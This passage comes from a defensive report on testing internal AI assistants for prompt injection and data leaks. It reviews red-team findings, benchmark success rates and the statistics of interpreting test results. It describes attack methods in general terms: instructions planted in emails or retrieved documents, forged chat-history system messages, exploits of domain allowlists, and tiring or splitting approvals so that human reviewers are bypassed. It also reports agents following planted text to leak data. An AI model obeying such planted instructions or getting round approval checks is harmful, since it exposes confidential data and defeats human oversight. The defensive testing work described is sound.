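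Anthropic was arguing for its automatic check, and the testers had less reason to be careful because they were not working on their own projects. A consultant would probably look harder at an email going to her own client. Anthropic also found that users reject 39% of the plans Claude shows them, compared with 3% of individual permission requests. This suggests that the tool should rarely ask for approval, and should show the recipient and the full contents when it does.

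As OpenAI points out, approval also comes after the assistant has read sensitive data, which might still leak by another route whatever the reviewer decides about the message. Even a careful reviewer won't see text hidden in invisible characters.

Limiting an agent's access reduces successful attacks without relying on anyone to notice them. Alhindi ran agents on banking and workplace-chat tasks from AgentDojo, a standard prompt injection benchmark. When the operating system let each agent use only the functions its task required, the share of attacks that succeeded fell from 48% to 7%. The remaining successful attacks used functions the task did require. Often the attacker had the agent send a payment to the wrong person, which was possible because permission to make payments did not restrict who received them.

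It is unclear how much narrow access reduces agents' usefulness. With no attack under way, agents completed 58% of tasks with narrow access and 68% with full access. The difference was not statistically significant, but with only 37 tasks, the test could easily have missed a real loss of that size. The test's permissions also came from the benchmark's own solutions, whereas a firm has to set permissions before it knows what employees will ask, so it will probably allow more. If the consulting firm limits each conversation to one client's project, an email from that client can't be used to make the tool open a competitor's files. But consultants also can't ask whether a colleague has solved the same problem before, which may be what they most want to know.

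The last option is usually the easiest. Willison, in *30 posts tagged “lethal-trifecta”*, welcomes ChatGPT's Lockdown Mode, which OpenAI released in June 2026. It limits outgoing network requests with fixed rules rather than a model that an attacker could manipulate. Hidden instructions can still distort an answer, and OpenAI's security chief says the mode gives up some functions and is meant for people at higher risk.

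Lists of approved domains have failed in other suppliers' products, as they did in Copilot. Anthropic let Claude Cowork, its agent for office work, contact only certain addresses, but these included Anthropic's own servers. Researchers showed that an attacker could receive files there through their own account. Salesforce had left an expired domain on its agent's list. Researchers bought the domain and, in a test, received customer data there. Salesforce then corrected the list and added a check on outgoing links.

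It makes sense for the consulting firm to first close the routes for sending data out that few employees need, then limit search to one project by default, and require human approval only for messages to outsiders. Consultants who need to search all projects could use a separate mode that can't read incoming mail or open the web.

### Checking the diagram against the running system

A threat model can reveal a missing path, such as the partners' assistant, without anyone running an attack. It can also establish the worst case. If the firm's assistant can send mail freely, following a single malicious instruction in a client's email could expose every file the consultant has permission to open. A better language model makes this less likely but doesn't reduce the number of files at risk.

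Analysis on paper can't establish whether a particular defence works. The table's control for web pages is to fetch only addresses that the user typed or a search returned. Anthropic used nearly the same rule for Claude's web tool, with an exception for links on pages that Claude had already fetched. The rule and its exception could both have looked reasonable on a diagram, but Willison describes how a researcher used the exception to extract a user's name, home city and employer. Anthropic then removed the exception.

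The diagram may also be wrong. Alhindi's analysis correctly identified which agents the planted note could reach, partly because he generated it from the same files that the operating system used to enforce permissions. Most companies have no such files. Their permissions are spread across access tokens, shared folders, network rules and code, so someone has to assemble the diagram by hand. A diagram based on McKinsey's policy of denying access by default would have omitted Lilli's 22 open endpoints.

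The firm can catch some of these errors before launch by comparing the diagram with a scan of its endpoints, the list of tools the application offers the model, and the accounts that can write to the prompt store. It needs to repeat the comparison when the system changes, because an update may allow a read-only file connector to edit files. OpenAI recommends keeping such new actions switched off until the person responsible has reviewed them.

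## What red teams report from testing many products

Finding out whether a defence works requires attacking the running system. A Microsoft team has done this to AI products since 2018. *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (Bullwinkel, Minnich and colleagues, 2025) describes what the team learned from more than 80 operations between 2021 and October 2024. Other testers have published findings that range in scope from a single chatbot to thousands of penetration tests.

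### Microsoft's 100 products

Apps and features made up 45% of the products Microsoft red teamed, models 24%, plugins 16% and copilots 15%, according to SC Media's *Microsoft shares insights from red teaming 100 GenAI products*. So about three-quarters were software built around a model, like an internal assistant. Bullwinkel and colleagues don't separate tools for employees from products for customers.

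The team describes every attack using the same five components. The table shows them for a hypothetical example and a real case, both from Microsoft's account.

| Component | Email assistant (hypothetical) | Video service (real) |
|---|---|---|
| System | An assistant that summarises a user's email | An AI application that processes videos |
| Actor | A scammer | A malicious user |
| Technique | An instruction hidden in an email | A malicious video file |
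| Weakness | The model confuses instructions with data | An outdated video component |
| Impact | A harmful link in the summary, which could lead to data theft | Possible access to internal resources |

The video service used an old version of FFmpeg, a common video-processing program. That version allowed server-side request forgery, in which an attacker gets a server to send requests on their behalf. The server could reach internal resources that an outsider couldn't. The product team updated FFmpeg and moved it into an isolated environment without network access. The isolation is probably the more valuable fix, because it should also contain future flaws in FFmpeg.

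This attack did not involve the language model. An internal assistant that accepts slides, scans or recordings needs similar software to read them, so its testers should upload such files too.

Public records suggest that such flaws are very common. *LLM-Enabled Open-Source Systems in the Wild* (2026) analysed 295 security advisories for language-model software. Code injection was the most frequent weakness, and the researchers found no type of coding flaw specific to language models. The advisories probably understate prompt injection, because an advisory usually announces a fix to code and prompt injection often has no such fix.

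Bullwinkel and colleagues recommend starting from the harm and working back to the ways it could happen. If the buyer's company asks testers to break the chat page, they may collect silly answers. Asking them how one haulier could learn another's prices makes them look at email, images and file permissions.

The team also found that simple, handwritten attacks often work as well as methods that calculate the best wording from the model's internal numbers. Those methods usually require full access to the model, which most commercial systems don't provide. A small organisation can therefore do useful testing without machine-learning researchers.

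Many operations combined several weaknesses. In one, as with SearchLeak, the danger came from the combination. Testers got a system to reveal its internal functions, then used planted text to make it write a script that called those functions. When the script ran, it sent out private user data.

Readers can't check most of these lessons against the operations they came from. Four of the five published case studies concern harmful or biased output, such as a chatbot's replies to a distressed user. The fifth, the video case, involves a conventional security flaw, and none of the five describes an assistant leaking company files.

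### How an engagement runs

An engagement begins with a written scope that lists the harms to look for, the systems testers may attack and the dates. The testers then need accounts with an ordinary employee's permissions and, ideally, the system prompt and the list of tools.

Withholding these details to make the test harder mostly wastes the testers' time. Microsoft's *Updating the taxonomy of failure modes in agentic AI systems* (2026), which draws on 12 months of engagements, reports that many of the most damaging attacks depended on internal details, and that testers could often get them just by asking the assistant.

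Next, a tester probes the assistant by hand, perhaps spending a day finding out what it can open and send, trying a few attacks on each input path and noting odd behaviour. Software then rewords or translates the most promising attempts and runs each version several times.

Because the same input can give different results, testers should report how many times they tried an attack on a model, how many times it worked, and what damage it would do.

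Microsoft's red team only identifies risks, while the product teams repair them. Bullwinkel and colleagues recommend several rounds of attack and repair, partly because a repair can introduce a new risk.

Retests, like leak tests, need many runs. If an attack works in 10% of runs and a repair does nothing, ten runs in a row still have a 35% chance of all being clean (0.9¹⁰ ≈ 0.35). It takes 29 runs to bring that chance below 5%. The retest should also include new variations of the attack.

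RAMPART, a free tool that Microsoft released in May 2026, turns a red team's findings into tests that can run every time developers change the software. Developers can repeat each test and set a pass mark. Microsoft's *Introducing RAMPART and Clarity* (2026) gives the example of requiring a safe result in at least 80% of runs. That would be much too lenient for data theft, because an attack that works in 20% of runs has an 89% chance of succeeding at least once in ten attempts (1 − 0.8¹⁰).

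### What PyRIT automates

Microsoft's red team generates variations with PyRIT, a free toolkit it released in 2024. Lopez Munoz, Minnich and colleagues (2024) describe its six components in *PyRIT*. Datasets supply the starting prompts, converters rewrite them, and targets deliver them to the system. Scorers rate the responses, memory stores the exchanges, and orchestrators combine these steps into an attack. An orchestrator can also use a second model to read each response and write the next attempt.

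The main benefit is speed. Microsoft (2024) reports that in one exercise on a Copilot system, the team generated several thousand prompts for one category of harm and scored the answers in hours instead of weeks.

PyRIT can also deliver test content outside the chat box, by email or on a web page. But someone has to decide to use it that way, set up the mailbox, and make sure the assistant reads the message.

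In an early demonstration, PyRIT used GPT-4o to play Gandalf, a game in which the player has to get a password out of a chatbot. It extracted the passwords for the first four of ten levels. Current models would probably get further.

Scoring answers is harder to automate than generating prompts. The scorer is often another language model. Bullwinkel and colleagues find this good enough for simple tasks such as recognising hate speech, but they rely on specialists for subjects such as medicine and cybersecurity. Leak tests can partly avoid the problem by using marker documents that contain an invented fact, because a text search will find that fact in an answer unless the model has reworded or encoded it.

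Testing companies disagree about how much of the work people still need to do. Cobalt's *The AI Pentesting Pulse* reports that 78% of security teams surveyed had seen purely automated scanners miss critical flaws. Cobalt has an interest in this answer because it sells tests led by human experts, while CodeWall has an interest in the opposite answer. Microsoft's experience suggests using software to cover many cases and repeat tests, and people to choose which harms to test for and to combine weaknesses.

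### Singapore's pilot and the manufacturer's chatbot

Singapore's Global AI Assurance Pilot, which began in February 2025, paired organisations that used generative AI with outside testing firms. AI Verify Foundation's *Assurance Pilot Main Report* (2025) covers 17 applications, 12 of them for internal users. Sixteen were already live, some only for a limited group, so the report is mostly evidence about testing after launch. Testers red-teamed seven of the applications.

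The test closest to this subject involved a high-tech manufacturer's internal chatbot, which used RAG to answer questions about product specifications and troubleshooting. The testing firm, Vulcan, attacked it through an API with over 800 test cases each in English and Chinese. It generated many of them automatically from the chatbot's system prompt, with about 40 cases per threat in each language. The engagement took two weeks.

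AI Verify Foundation reports in its case study that attacks in Chinese succeeded nearly twice as often as those in English. In one example, the chatbot refused to reveal sales commission rates when asked in English but answered the same request in Chinese. The developers had extended the model's vocabulary and trained it further to handle Chinese well, so a model can evidently be fluent in a language and still be easier to attack in it.

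The case study doesn't give the success rates, so "nearly double" could mean an increase from 2% to 4% or from 40% to 80%. The scoring also leaves some doubt about whether real data leaked. The automated judge failed any answer that served the attacker's goal, so it would have counted invented commission rates as a leak too.

Other evidence on languages is mixed. When Microsoft's red team tested its Phi-3.5 models in Chinese, Spanish and Dutch, refusals and resistance to attack carried over surprisingly well from English. In January 2026, Singapore held a contest in which more than 80 testers tried to extract secrets from simulated applications. IMDA's *Challenge Report* (2026) gives these success rates per attempt (IMDA is Singapore's infocomm regulator):

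| Type of attack | English | Regional languages |
|---|---|---|
| Unusual spellings, encodings or characters | 22% | 53% |
| Hidden intent that the application fails to recognise in a given language | 48% | 59% |
| Requests presented as technical or other tasks | 46% | 47% |
| Appeals to politeness, authority or local custom | 38% | 26% |

The regional languages did much worse on one type of attack, somewhat worse on another, and better on the third. The applications were exercises, some deliberately easy, so the rates don't apply to real products. But the results are a good reason to have fluent speakers test every language that employees use. They also confirm the need for repeated runs, because identical prompts leaked the secret only some of the time.

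Vulcan also found that retrieval made the manufacturer's chatbot more accurate but gave it more confidential information to leak. AI Verify Foundation recommends masking the most confidential details before indexing a document, and checking that the user is allowed to see each document. Masking still protects those details if the permission check fails.

Vulcan then sent so many requests that it exceeded the manufacturer's limit for stopping traffic floods, and the API shut down temporarily, interrupting the test. The manufacturer's project team consisted of product managers and compliance and audit staff. Someone who ran the network might have anticipated the problem.

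AI Verify Foundation suggests sending test requests more slowly or exempting the testers' addresses from the rate limit. Testers should also check their results for error messages, because an automated judge that checks only for harmful answers could count a blocked request as a pass. A chatbot that was offline for half the test would then seem very secure.

### Flaws that red teams keep finding

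In October 2025, NVIDIA's AI red team published advice based on its pre-production assessments of dozens of applications. The team singles out three recurring flaws.

The first is running model-written code without isolating it properly. Developers may add this feature to draw charts or do calculations, but an attacker can use it to take over the application by injecting an instruction. NVIDIA recommends having the application choose from a fixed list of permitted functions, or running the code in a sandbox. *Towards Demystifying and Repairing LLM-in-the-Loop Vulnerabilities* (2026) found that 20 of 41 published vulnerabilities that worked through a model involved running generated code or expressions.

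The second flaw is poor access control in RAG. The permissions on the original files may be wrong, or the index may copy files using an account that can read too much. Even when the file permissions are right, the index may use old ones because it takes time to register a change. Testers can check for this by removing a test account from a project and immediately using that account to ask about the project's files. NVIDIA also often finds that too many people can write to the document store. It suggests keeping outside email in a separate source, or letting users limit a search to their own or their colleagues' documents.

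The third is displaying active links and images in answers, which most of the Copilot attacks used to get data out. Researchers have known about this problem since 2023, but NVIDIA still finds it.

A chatbot's conversation history is also an input path, and it is easy to miss. *5 lessons from red teaming AI applications* (Daniels and Muneer, 2026), from Google's security consultancy Mandiant, describes a bank's chatbot that was not yet in production. With each question, the user's browser sent the earlier conversation back to the server, which trusted it. The testers added false system messages to this history, and the chatbot then made unauthorised account changes. Daniels and Muneer recommend signing the history cryptographically, so that the server can detect changes, and blocking system messages from the user's side. The testers also found an exposed endpoint with a SQL injection flaw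 much like Lilli's.

In Microsoft's 2026 findings, testers got into agents most reliably through planted outside content, and human approval was the safeguard they bypassed most consistently. They wore reviewers down with requests or split a harmful action into steps that each looked harmless. Some attacks avoided approval entirely. Microsoft now advises developers to generate the approval message from the actual tool call. If the agent writes the message, an attacker who controls the agent also controls what the reviewer reads.

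### What the counts mean

Three security vendors published figures in 2026 that cover many engagements. CyberCX (2026) reports on its own tests. Cyentia Institute's *State of Pentesting Report 2026* (2026) analyses tests by Cobalt, its partner on the report. Security Magazine's *AI Applications Contain Security Vulnerabilities, According to Report* (2026) reports BreachLock's figures.

| Vendor figures from | Tests of all kinds | Result for AI applications | Comparison |
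|---|---|---|---|
| CyberCX | Over 7,500 engagements in three years | Half of penetration tests had a severe finding | Almost double the rate for web applications |
| Cyentia Institute | Over 16,500 penetration tests in five years | 32% of findings were high risk | 12% across all tests |
| Security Magazine, on BreachLock | Not given | All had a flaw on OWASP's list for language models; 28% had prompt injection | Not given |

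The totals include tests of every kind, only some of which involved AI. CyberCX's percentage is the share of tests with at least one severe finding, while Cyentia's is the share of findings that are high risk. If testers record fewer minor faults in AI applications, Cyentia's figure for those applications will be higher even if serious faults are no more common. CyberCX's figure avoids this problem, but it could still be inflated if organisations pay to test mainly the AI tools that worry them most.

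BreachLock's 28% figure for prompt injection seems low, since no current model reliably resists it. Its testers may have recorded an injection only when it caused some harm, or they may have had little time. An application without such a finding may still be vulnerable. In Cobalt's data, prompt injection accounts for 37.6% of AI findings, so most findings are other problems.

Organisations fixed only 38% of the high-risk flaws that Cobalt's testers found in AI applications, up from 21% a year earlier but still the lowest rate for any type of test. The median repair time rose from 19 to 36 days. Cobalt says this is because teams have moved on from easy repairs to difficult ones. That is plausible, but it is hard to tell whether teams have simply become slower.

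### Where the reports agree and what they omit

Microsoft, NVIDIA, Mandiant and Cobalt all report ordinary software flaws alongside attacks on the model. This is their best-supported conclusion, because the public advisories show the same pattern and don't come from one vendor's customers. Microsoft and NVIDIA also agree that outside content is a major entry point for attackers.

The reports give much weaker evidence of how often attacks succeed. Microsoft describes some failures as occurring at "high frequency" but gives no counts, and NVIDIA doesn't disclose how many of its dozens of applications had each flaw. A list of ten assistants fooled by planted emails would look the same whether the team had tested 12 assistants or 100.

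As with builders' accounts, the published cases are probably not typical. Microsoft says that lessons from red teaming "tend to stay locked inside individual engagement reports". The organisers of the Singapore pilot chose not to ask for the test results, which probably made it easier to recruit companies. Without those results, the pilot shows how people tested the 17 applications, but not how many failed.

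### How scope causes missed paths

Testers can find flaws only where they are allowed to look, and the product's owner usually decides where that is. In the Singapore pilot, each organisation chose the risks that mattered most to it. The pilot's tally has 15 applications under inaccuracy, but only three each under security and inappropriate disclosure of data. Choosing what to test was harder than running the tests, according to AI Verify Foundation's *Testing Real World GenAI Systems*.

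Owners often have sensible reasons for a narrow scope. Vulcan's price depended partly on the number of threats it tested. Testing a live mailbox can expose private messages, and attacking a supplier's service requires the supplier's consent. But each exclusion leaves an attack path untested, and a manager who reads only "red team completed" won't know which paths were excluded.

Vulcan attacked the manufacturer's chatbot from the user's side, and the case study mentions no test with instructions planted in a retrieved document. Even with a perfect score, then, the manufacturer would have learned little about the risk from hidden text in a supplier's manual. Testers who only typed questions into the bank's chatbot would also have missed the problem with altered chat history, because the normal chat page sends back the real conversation.

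Feffer and Sinha (2024), in *Red-Teaming for Generative AI*, surveyed published exercises and research and found it unclear what red teaming means in practice. They accept that companies may do effective red teaming in private, but argue that presenting it as a solution to every risk verges on "security theater". A vague scope makes this easy to do, even unintentionally.

An organisation can reduce the problem by having someone other than the product's owner compare the scope with the threat model's list of input paths. The final report should state which paths the testers left out, why, and who accepted the risk.

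## What controlled experiments show about test results

Red teams often summarise their work as an attack success rate, but the rate for the same model can vary widely between tests. *Exploiting Web Search Tools of AI Agents for Data Exfiltration* (Rall, Bauer and colleagues, 2025) tested a fixed list of known attacks on assistants that could open web pages and search a company's files. OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-20b leaked secret information in 1.0% of attempts. In *PIPETTE* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026), software that kept rewriting its attacks succeeded against the same model on 92.5% of tasks. The tasks were different, so the attacks don't explain the whole gap, but the first result alone would have made the model look almost immune.

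### What the rate depends on

Test results depend on the number of attempts as well as the choice of attacks. Rall and colleagues tried each version of their attack once, and note that repeated tries could succeed more often. In a study by He and colleagues, testers made up to 248 attempts on each task and counted the attack as successful if any attempt worked. The first study's success rate is per attempt and the second's is per task, so the rates would differ even if the attacks were equally effective.

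The attack success rate also depends on what data the assistant can access during the test. If the buyer's assistant can't open contract files that day, attempts to steal contract prices will have a 0% success rate, however easy the model is to manipulate. The rate doesn't measure the size of a loss, because a leaked budget figure and a leaked mailbox each count as one success.

Finally, testers have to decide what counts as a successful attack. An attack may get the assistant to draft an email to an outsider but fail to get it sent. They can reasonably count that as a success, a failure or something in between, as long as they disclose which.

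### AgentRedBench

Dingeto and Leeney (2026), in *AgentRedBench*, tested conditions closer to those of a workplace assistant. They built 215 scenarios around imitations of 24 workplace services, including Gmail, Slack and Salesforce. In each scenario, a user makes an ordinary request and the assistant reads a record that an attacker has altered. A language model writes new attack text for every run. It gets up to five attempts and feedback on why earlier ones failed.

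Without a guard, attacks succeeded in 32% of scenarios against Claude Sonnet 4.6, 81% against Gemini 3 Flash, and at least 64% against each of the other six models. However, two of the five attack types almost never worked on any model, because the user had set a clear limit, such as changing only the description in a record. Employees who give precise instructions may therefore be somewhat safer.

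These rates are too high to use as forecasts. Dingeto and Leeney started with 1,731 candidate scenarios and kept only the 215 in which an attack had at least partly worked on Claude Haiku 4.5. Haiku then failed in 79.5% of those, or about 171. If the attacks in all the discarded scenarios had failed again, the attack success rate against Haiku across the whole pool would be about 10% (171 ÷ 1,731).

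They acknowledge that the rates are an upper bound and put more weight on the ranking of the models. But choosing scenarios for Haiku's weaknesses affects the ranking too, because it should make Haiku look worse compared with Sonnet. They attribute the gap between these two Anthropic models to training, which may be right, but these scenarios can't establish it.

Dingeto and Leeney also built a guard, a small classifier that checks each result from a connected service before the assistant reads it. They tested it on scenarios where attacks had already worked. For three models, it cut the success rate, including partial successes, from 86–88% to about 11%. For GPT-5.4-mini, the rate fell from 85.7% to 10.4% when partial successes were included, and from 61.7% to 5.8% when only complete successes were counted.

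The guard raised no false alarms on 110 harmless results, but according to the paper, the true false-alarm rate could still be as high as 2.7%. At that rate, a company whose assistant reads 1,000 such results a day would have about 27 interruptions a day.

The bigger limitation is that Dingeto and Leeney replayed the same attacks with the guard switched on. A model had written those attacks to beat an unguarded assistant, so none were designed to get past the guard. Dingeto and Leeney also work for StackOne, a company in this field, and trained the guard on attacks from their own benchmark. Encouragingly, the guard caught 85.5% and 90.0% of attacks written by two models whose attacks were not in its training data. It is probably worth having against careless attackers, but its performance against someone who has studied it is unknown.

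### Will the assistant retrieve the planted text?

AgentRedBench puts the attack in a record that the assistant is going to read. Many earlier experiments similarly assumed that the assistant would read the malicious text. Chang and colleagues describe three ways of arranging this: the user asks about the latest email, the document store contains only the malicious text, or the user's question includes words chosen to match it. Such tests measure what an assistant does after reading hostile text, but not how often it would read that text.

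The chance that an attack works on a given question is the product of two probabilities:

P(success) = P(retrieved) × P(followed, if retrieved)

If the model follows 80% of the planted instructions it reads, but the search retrieves them for only 5% of questions, the attack works on 4% of questions. Testers who assume the instructions are always retrieved would measure a success rate of 80%.

Chang and colleagues put the first probability, that of retrieval, at zero for untuned text. This understates the risk, because their text was only an instruction, unrelated to the questions. An email about haulage that also contains an instruction would match the buyer's question much better, and EchoLeak's long email on many topics was retrieved.

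Tuned text was a little less reliable in the two hardest collections, where it usually reached the top five more than 80% of the time. The number of documents made little difference, and collections of 36,000 and 5.4 million were both easy to attack. Success depended on how closely the genuine documents matched the question. In one collection, the fifth-best genuine document had an average similarity of 0.82 when the attack failed and 0.75 when it succeeded. Testers should therefore ask about subjects on which the company has few good documents, because planted text has fewer close matches to outrank there.

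An attacker who doesn't know which embedding model a company uses will find the attack harder. Text tuned on one small model reached the top results only 10% of the time when the search used OpenAI's model. But text tuned on OpenAI's model worked 74% of the time on average across the models tested, so changing the embedding model is not a reliable defence.

Chang and colleagues also tested both steps together. A single planted email got a group of GPT-4o agents to send out secret login keys in over 80% of trials, after a general question about a subject that many genuine emails covered. GPT-4o is an old model, and a newer one would probably follow the email less often. But the search step might be just as vulnerable, since newer and larger embedding models were no safer in these tests.

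It is best to report the two probabilities separately. If a test finds no leaks only because the search never returned the planted email, leaks could suddenly appear after a change to the index or to the number of passages the search returns.

### Fixed lists and adaptive attacks

An adaptive attack is adjusted to the particular defence it faces. Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), in *The Attacker Moves Second*, tested 12 published defences this way. The developers of most of these defences had reported attack success rates near zero, typically against fixed lists of old attacks or general-purpose search methods. Adaptive attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the 12 defences.

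A company might buy or copy several of the defences. Two add markers or reminders to the prompt to keep the model on the user's task. Attacks from a fixed list succeeded against them as little as 1% of the time, while adaptive attacks succeeded more than 95% of the time. Against a model trained to ignore planted instructions, fixed attacks succeeded 2% of the time and adaptive ones 96%. Of four classifiers that screen text, three let through more than 90% of the adaptive attacks and the fourth let through 71%.

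Another defence, MELON, runs the assistant a second time with a different task to see whether it still takes the same actions. An automated search for attacks beat it 76% of the time without details of how it worked and 95% of the time with them. Keeping those details secret therefore helped a little, but not enough to rely on.

Nasr and colleagues also ran a competition with more than 500 participants. On a selected set of tests, the automated search succeeded 69% of the time, while the human attackers collectively succeeded on every test. A company that hires two testers for two weeks probably won't get the same coverage.

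These experiments deliberately favoured the attacker, who had plenty of computing power and, when attacking classifiers, could see how suspicious each attempt looked. An outsider emailing a company's assistant usually gets far less feedback. But if the company uses a commercial product, an attacker can buy a licence and practise on their own copy. If the assistant was built in-house, an outsider would have to practise on an imitation, which is probably less effective.

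The results are therefore poor predictors of how often real attacks will succeed, but they show that a low attack success rate on a fixed list of attacks is weak evidence that a system will withstand a determined attacker. Zhan, Fang and colleagues had already bypassed eight defences, with success rates above 50%, in *Adaptive Attacks Break Defenses Against Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks on LLM Agents* (2025). Nasr and colleagues still consider classifiers useful for stopping unsophisticated attacks.

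Google DeepMind also found, in *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025), that defences that did well against fixed attacks on its own model, Gemini, were much weaker against adaptive ones. In *Google Workspace’s continuous approach to mitigating indirect prompt injections*, Gavish (2026) writes that indirect prompt injection is not a problem "you “solve” and move on".

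Fixed lists are still worth running after every software change, because they take little effort to run and show whether an old repair has stopped working. But they can't show how the assistant will respond to an attack that isn't on the list.

### Searches that keep finding the same weakness

Developers increasingly use software to find attacks and then train the model to resist them. OpenAI does this with GPT-Red, a model that attacks its other models during their training. OpenAI reports that GPT-5.6 Sol failed one-sixth as often as the company's best model from four months earlier on its hardest benchmark for direct injection, where the user types the attack. Indirect injection, where the attack is in content the model reads, matters more for an internal assistant that reads outsiders' emails.

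Finding more attacks does not necessarily lead to a safer model. He et al. compared two existing attack generators, both trained with rewards for successful attacks. Against a small open model, one generator succeeded on 69% of 560 training tasks and the other on 33%. The researchers then trained the model on each generator's successful attacks and tested it on 40 unfamiliar tasks. After training on the more successful generator's attacks, the strongest unfamiliar attack succeeded on 47.5% of these tasks, compared with 27.5% after training on the other generator's attacks.

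The more successful generator gave the worse result in three of four such comparisons. Apart from the one just described, the differences were only one or two tasks out of 40. The experiment is fairly good evidence that extra successful attacks didn't help much, but weak evidence that they did harm.

The likely explanation is that once a generator finds a tactic that works, it can keep earning the reward by rewording it. He et al. used software to identify the tactics behind each successful attack, then measured how well the tactics found so far explained a separate set of attacks. For both existing generators, this measure stopped improving early, even though the generators were still finding successful attacks.

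The researchers' own system, PIPETTE, gives an extra reward for successful attacks that use new tactics. It also trains the model to finish the user's task, so that the model doesn't become safe merely by refusing to work. On the largest model tested, with 27 billion parameters, the stronger of two adaptive searches succeeded 5% of the time, down from 70%. On gpt-oss-20b, its success rate fell from 92.5% to 10%. The models completed almost as many ordinary tasks as before.

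This is one of the more promising results for training as a defence. However, the searches used a small attacking model with no instructions aimed at PIPETTE, so they adapted to the assistant's responses but not to the design of the defence. The next test should be an attack by people who know how PIPETTE works, as in the work of Nasr and colleagues.

A company can make the same mistake without training a model. Suppose its testing software finds 7,000 successful attacks, the developers block them, and a rerun finds none. If all 7,000 were versions of one trick, the company has fixed one weakness and may still have a dozen others. The number of different weaknesses found is more informative than the number of successful attacks.

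*PI-Hunter* (He, Miculicich and colleagues, 2026) describes software that temporarily blocks each planted instruction it finds, so that it doesn't keep finding the same ones. The software varies the user's questions rather than the attack, writing realistic requests that lead the assistant to each connected source. It also records which source and tool brought in hostile text. That record would be more useful than a single success rate to a company checking its input paths.

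### What system cards reveal about current models

Developers publish some of their test results in system cards, the documents that accompany new models. The table gives figures from three cards released in 2026, as reported by VentureBeat, the agency Digital Applied (2026) and the security vendor NeuralTrust. Newer models have come out since then.

| Model and date of card | Setting | Result | Reported by |
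|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6, February | Restricted coding environment | No success in 200 attempts | VentureBeat |
| Claude Opus 4.6, February | Graphical interface, no added safeguards | 17.8% on one attempt, 78.6% by the 200th | VentureBeat |
| Claude Opus 4.6, February | Graphical interface, with safeguards | 57.1% by the 200th attempt | VentureBeat |
| Claude Fable 5, June | Coding, adaptive attacks | 0.41%, with 200 attempts per scenario | Digital Applied |
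| GPT-5.6 Sol, June | Connectors to other services | Robustness score of 1.000 | NeuralTrust |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, June | Function calling | Robustness score of 0.910 | NeuralTrust |

Newer models seem harder to attack. Digital Applied reports 2.09% for Claude Opus 4.8 in the coding test where Fable 5 had 0.41%. Anthropic reports that Mythos 5, released alongside Fable 5, achieved the best result yet on a prompt injection benchmark by the security company Gray Swan.

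Whether an attack succeeds can depend as much on the setting as on the model. Every attack on Opus 4.6 failed in one environment, but in another, attacks usually succeeded eventually. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 had few failures on direct injection but more when attacks came through tools and outside content, which an internal assistant depends on.

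A small percentage is also easy to misread, so anyone relying on one should check whether it was measured per scenario or per attempt. If 0.41% were the share of scenarios in which at least one of 200 attempts worked, it would be an excellent result. If it were the success rate of each attempt, 200 independent attempts would have a 56% chance of at least one success (1 − 0.9959²⁰⁰).

System cards are useful for choosing between versions of one developer's model if the test has stayed the same. They are less useful for comparing developers because Anthropic and OpenAI use different injection tests, as VentureBeat points out. They also cannot cover a particular company's file permissions, search index or connected services. A company that builds its own assistant should also check whether the safeguards that produced the better results are included with the model or only in the developer's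 own products.

Willison (2026) describes an encouraging result from a public challenge in which people emailed an assistant running on Opus 4.6 and tried to make it reveal a secret. Nobody had succeeded after 6,000 attempts. This is better evidence than 6,000 replayed attacks, because the entrants could invent their own. But the assistant had explicit rules against revealing credentials or following emailed instructions to do so. Such rules are easier to write for one known secret than for everything confidential in a company's files.

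### How much a clean test proves

The formula for leak tests with marker documents applies to attacks too. If n independent attempts all fail, the highest success rate p that is still plausible, at 95% confidence, is given by:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

When n attack attempts all fail, the 95% upper confidence bound on the success rate is roughly 3 ÷ n for small rates, so after 300 failed attempts the rate could still be about 1%. At that rate, an attacker with 100 tries has a 63% chance of succeeding at least once (1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰).

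| Clean attempts in the test | Highest plausible success rate | Chance of at least one success in 100 tries at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 9.5% | Over 99.9% |
| 300 | 1.0% | 63% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 9.5% |

The last column shows a worst case, and the true rate may be far lower. Still, to be 95% confident that an attacker with 100 tries has less than a 5% chance of succeeding, testers would need to make about 5,800 attempts without a single success. Software can make that many attempts, but it is harder to make them independent, as the calculation assumes.

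Similar attacks tend to succeed or fail together. If 300 attempts consist of ten tactics, each worded in 30 ways, and the wording makes no difference, the testers have made only ten independent attempts. If all ten fail, the true success rate could still plausibly be as high as 26%.

Adaptive attackers violate the assumption more seriously. The formula treats every attempt as a random draw from one pool of attacks with a fixed success rate. An adaptive attacker learns from each failure, so the fiftieth attempt may be much more likely to work than the first. The attacker may also use attacks outside the testers' pool. If all 300 test emails were in English, the 1% limit applies only to English emails like those. It does not cover an attacker who switches to Chinese after ten failures, a switch that might well have worked on the manufacturer's chatbot in Singapore.

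Averages can also hide large differences between scenarios. On Opus 4.6's graphical interface, only 78.6% of attacks had succeeded by the 200th attempt. If every attempt had had an independent 17.8% chance of success, about 98% would have succeeded within 20. The gap probably arose because attacks succeeded quickly in some scenarios and almost never in others.

The same could easily be true of a company's input paths. The invented consulting firm's threat model lists nine of them. If testers attack each path equally often and 1% of all attempts succeed, eight paths may be secure while the other fails 9% of the time. An attacker who finds the weak path has a 61% chance of succeeding at least once in ten tries (1 − 0.91¹⁰). Testers should therefore report the attempts and successes for each path separately.

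They should also spend part of their time on adaptive attacks. Nasr and colleagues recommend telling human testers how the defences work, and suggest that developers try to break their own, since they are often best placed to find the weak points. For a small company, a few days of this would probably reveal more than another thousand attacks from a list. If the testers find nothing, the company has good reason to trust the assistant more, but it should still limit what the assistant can open and send.

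## Pre-launch security review in official guidance and in surveys

Official guidance covers most of the steps in a pre-launch security review, but the steps are spread across several documents, few of which are binding on private companies.

### The documents and whom they bind

NIST's 2024 generative AI profile, a voluntary supplement to its AI Risk Management Framework, suggests actions ranging from keeping an inventory of tools to red teaming. NIST (2026) released a draft successor to the framework on 9 December and is collecting comments, so the first version remains current. The draft has "super intelligence" in its title because a September executive order replaced the term "artificial intelligence" in federal usage (White House, *Fact Sheet*, 2026), though both terms refer to the same technology.

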